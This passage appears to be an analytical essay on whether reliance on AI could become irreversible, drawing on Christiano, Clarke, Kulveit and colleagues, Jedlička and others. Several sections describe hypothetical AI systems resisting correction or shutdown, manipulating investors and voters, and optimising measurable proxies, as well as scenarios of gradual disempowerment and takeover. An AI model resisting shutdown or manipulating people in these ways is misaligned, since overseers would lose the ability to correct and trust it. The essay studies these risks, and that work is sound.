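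By early August the administration had reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for such models. It had not released the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, Lawfare, 2026). According to the law firm Spencer Fane, Lutnick kept the right to reimpose controls on Anthropic if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. An overseer that can take a product off the market in an afternoon has not lost control of it, whether or not it uses that power well.

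Customers responded by becoming less dependent on any single supplier. In *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) writes that companies learned from the shutdown to keep a fallback, and that many more American firms were talking about open models, which they can download and run on their own computers. The most capable of these were Chinese, which brought its own political risks. The research firm Gartner (2026) advised executives to build software that works with any model.

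A company that follows this advice moves from the third row of the table above to the second. It can lose any one model with little trouble, so overseers should find each model easier to withdraw. But the company has also spent money on the assumption that somebody will always sell it a good model, and it would lose as much as before if every model disappeared. Nobody in these episodes tested whether that wider dependence could become permanent, because nobody tried to remove AI models as a class.

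No one measured what users lost. The evidence consists of protests, open letters and a legal complaint, all from people who wanted a model back, and it includes little about customers who switched to another model and carried on. The interruptions were also short, and Fable was too new for many firms to have reorganised their work around it. An outage at several large providers at once, lasting long enough for researchers to count the work left undone, would be much more informative.

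## Whether dependence on AI could become permanent

Somebody with authority could have stopped any of the systems described so far by accepting the losses. Several writers on AI risk argue that the same pressures could eventually make it impossible for people to regain control, even if they accepted the losses. Nobody can test this directly, because it concerns a future economy in which AI does most of the work and makes most of the decisions. The argument depends on scenarios, a few historical comparisons and reasoning about incentives, so it is much less certain than the conclusions drawn from the earlier cases.

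### Getting what you can measure

The best-known scenario is in the first part of *What failure looks like*, a 2019 blog post by AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It involves no sudden rebellion by machines.

Machine learning improves by trial and error, so it helps most with goals that give quick, clear results. It can help someone persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because they can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It helps far less with informing Bob's decision about whether Alice would make the country better, because nobody gets a quick, clear result to learn from. Christiano expects this difference to appear everywhere. He thinks companies will get better at making profits, police forces at reducing reported crime, and governments at seeming to solve problems, while what these measures are meant to track improves more slowly or gets worse.

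Even without AI, a measure can drift far from its goal, as it has in police departments. Clarke describes CompStat, a system that American departments use to track crime and judge officers. In one year New York's reported crime was down 80 per cent, but officers said in interviews that crime was down only about 40 per cent. If they were right, about half of the reported drop was not real.

In Christiano's story, people notice such problems for a while and fix the measures. Then the systems become too complex for anyone to check without more machine learning, which also has to optimize for something measurable. Investors try to do good with their profits, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Some countries slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily. People do get richer for a time, so well-informed observers disagree about whether anything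 is wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone sees that something is.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected in the comments that this halfway state would not last. He argued that if people had AI that mostly did what they wanted, they would use it to build better AI and to undo things like Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. If they could no longer do that, they would soon lose almost all control, including over the armed forces. Christiano agreed that the slow period might look brief to an onlooker, perhaps a year or so, but he had concentrated on it because it was the last time anyone could have acted. He also thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

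Shulman's optimistic scenario assumes that whoever has the better tools wants to use them for repairs. Facebook's staff knew how to reduce the spread of false posts, but Zuckerberg would not extend the fix if it lowered engagement. Better AI would have made that fix easier to design, but it would not have changed how much engagement he was willing to give up for it.

### Why nobody would reverse it

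Christiano said little about why people would fail to turn back, and Clarke tried to fill the gap in 2020 with five mechanisms.

Short-term incentives are one reason dependence on AI could become permanent. A police chief may suspect that crime-predicting software is unfair to people of colour but keep it anyway, because the chief has a fixed budget and a target for reported crime, and dropping the software could damage the chief's career. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that keeping it might not be a mistake, since the alternative could be more crime, higher costs and human bias. Clarke accepted the point but added that the comparison should also include the chance that using the software now will make it harder to remove later.

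Regulatory capture works as it did for the railroads and oil companies Winner describes, with the people who profit from AI lobbying against limits on it. The lobbying is easier because AI's effects are ambiguous. Defenders can cite rising income, health and safety, which the systems are improving, while critics may have only a vague sense that life could be better.

To explain dependence, Clarke asks what would happen if research showed that electricity would eventually make the future worse. He expects people would modify the grid and look for faults in the research, but not give up electricity. AI could create a deeper dependence, because people would also lose skills. If AI did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, few people would pay to keep medical and law schools open.

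Finally, the AI systems might themselves resist correction, even without malice. For example, a system that aims to keep complaints about the police low would do worse at this if people switched it off. Clarke thinks a system with a narrow task and a daily deadline could do only limited harm, such as giving better protection to people who don't complain. One with broad abilities and long-term aims might divide its opponents or cut funding for research into better AI. Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on AI safety, commented that companies and governments have strong reasons to build the broader kind, because long-term planning is very useful for making money and winning wars.

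Clarke is inconsistent about which of these would make the loss permanent. His summary names dependency and opposition. Later he treats dependency, like the three mechanisms before it, as something that delays a correction and makes it more expensive, and says that opposition is why the correction would never succeed. The difference matters because dependency can grow out of ordinary business decisions, whereas permanent opposition requires systems that can outmanoeuvre the people in charge for as long as those people keep trying to correct them.

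### Climate change, farming and New Zealand

Clarke offers three historical precedents, and says himself that they are far from decisive.

Clarke uses climate change to illustrate incentives, ambiguity and capture. Power companies profited from burning fossil fuels, scientists did not reach a consensus until the 1990s, and five oil companies spent €251 million lobbying the European Union from 2010. He oddly leaves out dependency, though few things are harder to do without than fossil fuels. He acknowledges that the permanence is physical, because carbon dioxide stays in the air. Governments can still decide to emit less. The case therefore shows that delay can do permanent damage, which is different from permanently losing control.

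Farming is a better precedent for dependency. Many archaeologists think early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, because they ate a poorer diet, worked harder and lived close enough together for epidemics to spread, though others dispute this. But farming fed more people, and larger groups could drive out smaller ones. Suppose a valley could feed 100 hunter-gatherers or 1,000 farmers. Once it had 1,000 inhabitants, 900 of them would have to leave or starve before the rest could go back to hunting and gathering, even if everyone regretted farming and nobody opposed the return.

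Even so, some people gave up farming. The ancestors of the Moriori were Polynesian farmers who settled the Chatham Islands. Their crops would not grow there, so they lived by fishing, hunting and gathering for centuries. In 1835 Māori from New Zealand arrived with muskets, killed some of the Moriori and enslaved the rest. This fits Clarke's claim that people who live without a powerful technology lose out to competitors.

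Clarke's closest analogy is the British colonisation of New Zealand. Trade with the British made Māori tribes better off at first, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in wars with tribes that had them. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. In 1848 the British bought more than 30 per cent of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once the British were strong enough, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. Shah thought this closely resembled how he expected control over AI to fail.

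The analogy illustrates well how a series of sensible trades can end in a loss of power. But the British arrived with their own aims, an army and a government, and people disagree about whether AI systems would have anything equivalent. The loss has also been incomplete. Since 1975 New Zealand has had a tribunal to hear Māori claims, and governments have returned some land and paid compensation.

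Together, the precedents give some support to Clarke's summary over his later version. Dependency alone can be permanent, but in the farming case it was permanent only because most people would not have survived the change back. A society that relied on AI to grow and distribute food for eight billion people might be in the same position, but one that relied on it only to write advertisements would not.

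### When institutions no longer need people

The cases in earlier sections all concerned people's dependence on a system. In *Position*, a conference paper on what they call gradual disempowerment, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what happens when the system no longer needs people.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they could not function without human participation. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do this work, people would lose that second kind of influence even if elections continued. Losing influence in one area would then weaken it in others. Whoever owns the automated economy can influence the news and politics, so voters would find it harder to use politics to correct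 the economy.

People could become richer while losing power over their government. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, and a general strike would reduce that to 40. After automation it produces 300, and a general strike would reduce that to 285. The government could double everyone's income and still have little to fear from them, because a strike would now cut output by 5 per cent instead of 60 per cent.

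This is the most important addition to the argument because it explains why correction might become harder even for people who see the problem. But a government won't necessarily neglect people as soon as it stops needing them. Pensioners produce little but do well in many democracies because they vote. Norway gets much of its public revenue from oil and gas and is still a democracy, though it was one long before it found oil. Kulveit and colleagues would have to show that voting and law gradually weaken when people lose their economic leverage, and countries with strong institutions are the hardest test of that claim.

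*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people give up judgement when they use AI, suggests that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. Such teams could win business by working faster, even if their output reflected their members' values less well. Important work would then drift away from what people want while people were still nominally doing it.

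*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how competition could keep increasing dependence on AI. In its scenario, a firm first lets AI write emails, then manage projects, then run departments and supply chains. Business becomes too fast for human managers to follow, so rivals have to use AI as well, and everyone needs more AI to supervise the AI they already have. Eventually people can't remove AI from essential services without risking collapse, and they have lost the skills to run those services themselves. Armies also become dependent, because a force without AI would lose to one that had it. Nobody chooses to surrender authority, and each step saves time or money.

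The three also advise governments to adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully bring AI into military command, because a country that holds back will be weaker. They see where the incentives lead and still recommend following them, with safeguards, which is fairly good evidence that the incentives are strong.

The comparison with power grids is less convincing. The argument is that society could not switch off its AI any more than it could switch off its electricity, and that people would end up living in an economy they no longer managed. Americans could not do without electricity in 1978 either, but Congress still changed who was allowed to generate it. Governments may still be able to redirect a service that nobody can switch off, as long as somebody understands it well enough to give the orders. The loss of skills therefore matters more to the argument than the difficulty of a shutdown.

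### Conflict, slow adoption and other reasons for doubt

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks these scenarios leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines in detail the account by Kulveit and colleagues and another by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms build up until society collapses. Both include only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička argues that people in these accounts watch their own decline without organising, striking, rebelling or voting for someone who promises to stop it.

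Jedlička can draw on many historical examples of workers resisting new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI, and won rules about it in their contract. Workers whose jobs AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge rather than slide into dependence together, because the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and the Chinese government keeps tight control of its companies.

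His most original idea is that fear of advanced AI could change the course of AI development before such systems arrive. A bank can fail because enough depositors believe it will and withdraw their money. A widespread belief that AI will soon take control could instead prevent that outcome by provoking bans, strikes or upheaval. He calls such a disruption a "social singularity", in contrast to the technological singularity, the supposed point at which AI transforms the world.

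This is a strong objection to any account that treats decline as automatic. It applies less to Christiano's scenario, which includes public anger, demands for reform and countries that slow down. Christiano expects these responses to fail because the reforms are badly aimed and the cautious countries lose ground to the others. Jedlička's examples do not settle whether Christiano is wrong about that. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, that today's protests are too small to stop AI, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the people it was meant to remove. He also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs depend on the industry and who defend it, much like the aircraft workers in Winner's account.

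Jedlička disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues largely about timing. Strikes and revolts are powerful while the economy needs workers and the army needs soldiers. If people see what is coming and resist early, the pressures Jedlička describes could change the outcome, but if they wait until they feel the loss themselves, they may have little left to bargain with. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-assisted security forces to keep a revolution in check, which would be much more plausible late in the process than now.

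In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but they expect this to take decades. Building useful products takes longer than inventing a method, and changing organisations, laws and habits takes longer still. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around them. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can meanwhile keep control by familiar means, such as audits, monitoring, limits on what a system may do, and fail-safes. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and supervising AI.

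If AI spreads slowly, institutions will have time to notice that skills are being lost and pay to preserve them. The American military's use of Claude is mixed evidence, since adoption was fast even in classified systems, but the government expected to reverse it within six months. Slow change also does not guarantee safety. IG Farben took twenty years to commit itself to high-pressure chemistry, and American utilities built their political influence over most of a century.

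Readers on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, have raised narrower objections. Donald Hobson, commenting on Christiano's post, argued that systems that learn by trial and error will cause public scandals as they learn, which will slow their adoption. In his own post, Clarke answers this kind of objection by arguing that people ignore warnings that build up slowly, but if change is very fast, the first serious warning may come too late.

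In the discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one commenter called disempowerment a problem but "not really an existential threat by itself". Another thought it would be fine for people to lose power to a better and smarter system. That is a disagreement about values, which evidence about dependence can't resolve. But anyone who holds this view still has to explain who would judge whether the new system was better, and what they could do if it wasn't.

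A reader of the thread *Gradual disempowerment* wanted more concrete cases beyond the paper's discussion of rentier states, whose governments live off resources such as oil and so need little from taxpayers. Someone who appears to be a co-author conceded in the same thread that the paper had not explained well how gradual disempowerment relates to a sudden takeover by AI, and said that a major reason to worry about gradual disempowerment is that it raises the risk of takeover. This reasonably answers the commenter who saw no threat in disempowerment alone, because a society that has handed over its power stations and its police would be much easier to seize.

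### Whether people could take the work back

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) judge dependence on AI by whether people could reverse it in practice. They say that handing decisions to AI does not by itself prove that dependence is permanent, because people delegate all the time and change their minds. An organisation may have the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off but no workable way to carry on afterwards. It is in a much better position if it has an independent fallback, staff who still know how to do the work, and a changeover procedure it has tried.

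Suppose a hospital that uses AI to read scans stops hiring radiologists. It started with 20, each of whom could read 50 scans a day, and a tenth of them leave each year. If the hospital later wants to rebuild its staff, each remaining radiologist can train one new one every five years. These figures are invented and leave out further departures during the retraining.

| Years since the hospital stopped hiring | Radiologists left | Scans they could read in a day | Years needed to get back to 20 |
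|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 350 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 | 100 | 20 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | Impossible without outside help |

The hospital has the same legal right to stop using the AI in every row. Stopping gets harder slowly at first, and managers would see only a falling wage bill. After forty years the hospital needs outside help, which it can get if radiologists elsewhere still practise. A whole society reaches the last row only if the skill disappears everywhere, along with any usable way of relearning it. Jedlička's point about countries diverging matters here because one cautious country could preserve skills for all the others.

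A fallback also has to be independent of the system that fails. After Anthropic's newest models went offline, firms prepared to switch to another company's model, but switching would not help if the models shared a fault or if people wanted humans to make certain decisions again.

Sienicki and Sienicki set a high standard for claims that a loss would be permanent. Such claims must explain why recovery would stay out of reach, not just show severe disruption or a failure to recover by a certain date. None of the authors discussed here has fully met that standard. Kulveit and colleagues come closest on why people would lose their bargaining power, and Clarke on why they would lose the ability to do without AI, but a permanent loss probably requires both.

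The same paper shows why risk estimates can miss gradual disempowerment altogether. It divides the probability of a permanent disaster into two parts:

P(permanent disaster) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent disaster, given a catastrophe) + P(permanent disaster without a catastrophe)

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 per cent, and one catastrophe in ten leads to permanent disaster. Catastrophes then add 0.2 per cent to the total risk of permanent disaster. If the chance of losing control gradually, with no catastrophe, is 1 per cent, the total is 1.2 per cent, and five-sixths of it comes from gradual loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki give no such figures, and nobody has good ones. But an analyst who studied only catastrophes would in effect be treating the risk from gradual loss of control as zero.

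### What each side expects

Both sides expect AI to spread widely, some people to object, and many organisations to rely on it heavily. They disagree about what happens next. Some of the expectations below are explicit forecasts, and others follow from the arguments.

| | If control is being lost for good | If people can still pull back |
|---|---|---|
| After a serious AI failure | Operators patch the system and soon give it more to do | Lasting limits, or a return to human decisions |
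| Countries that restrict AI | They fall behind and drop the restrictions | They keep them, and differences between countries persist |
| Human skills | Employers stop training people even for essential work | Employers, insurers or regulators pay to keep a reserve |
| As AI replaces workers | Voters lose influence even where incomes rise | Workers and voters organise and win protections |
| Persuasion | AI becomes much better than people at manipulating voters and officials | AI does not clearly beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests |

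Narayanan and Kapoor made the forecast about persuasion themselves. It matters greatly to Christiano's scenario, in which manipulation finally stops people from noticing and correcting the problem.

Jedlička's position is harder to test than it looks, because he allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them. Ten quiet years would therefore fit both his view and the one he criticises. The row on skills is more useful because it can be checked without waiting for an upheaval. A hospital, bank or ministry could work without AI for one planned day a year and measure the share of essential work its staff finished. If that share fell every year and managers still declined to pay for training, that would be good evidence for Clarke's dependency mechanism, even if no AI system had ever resisted anyone.
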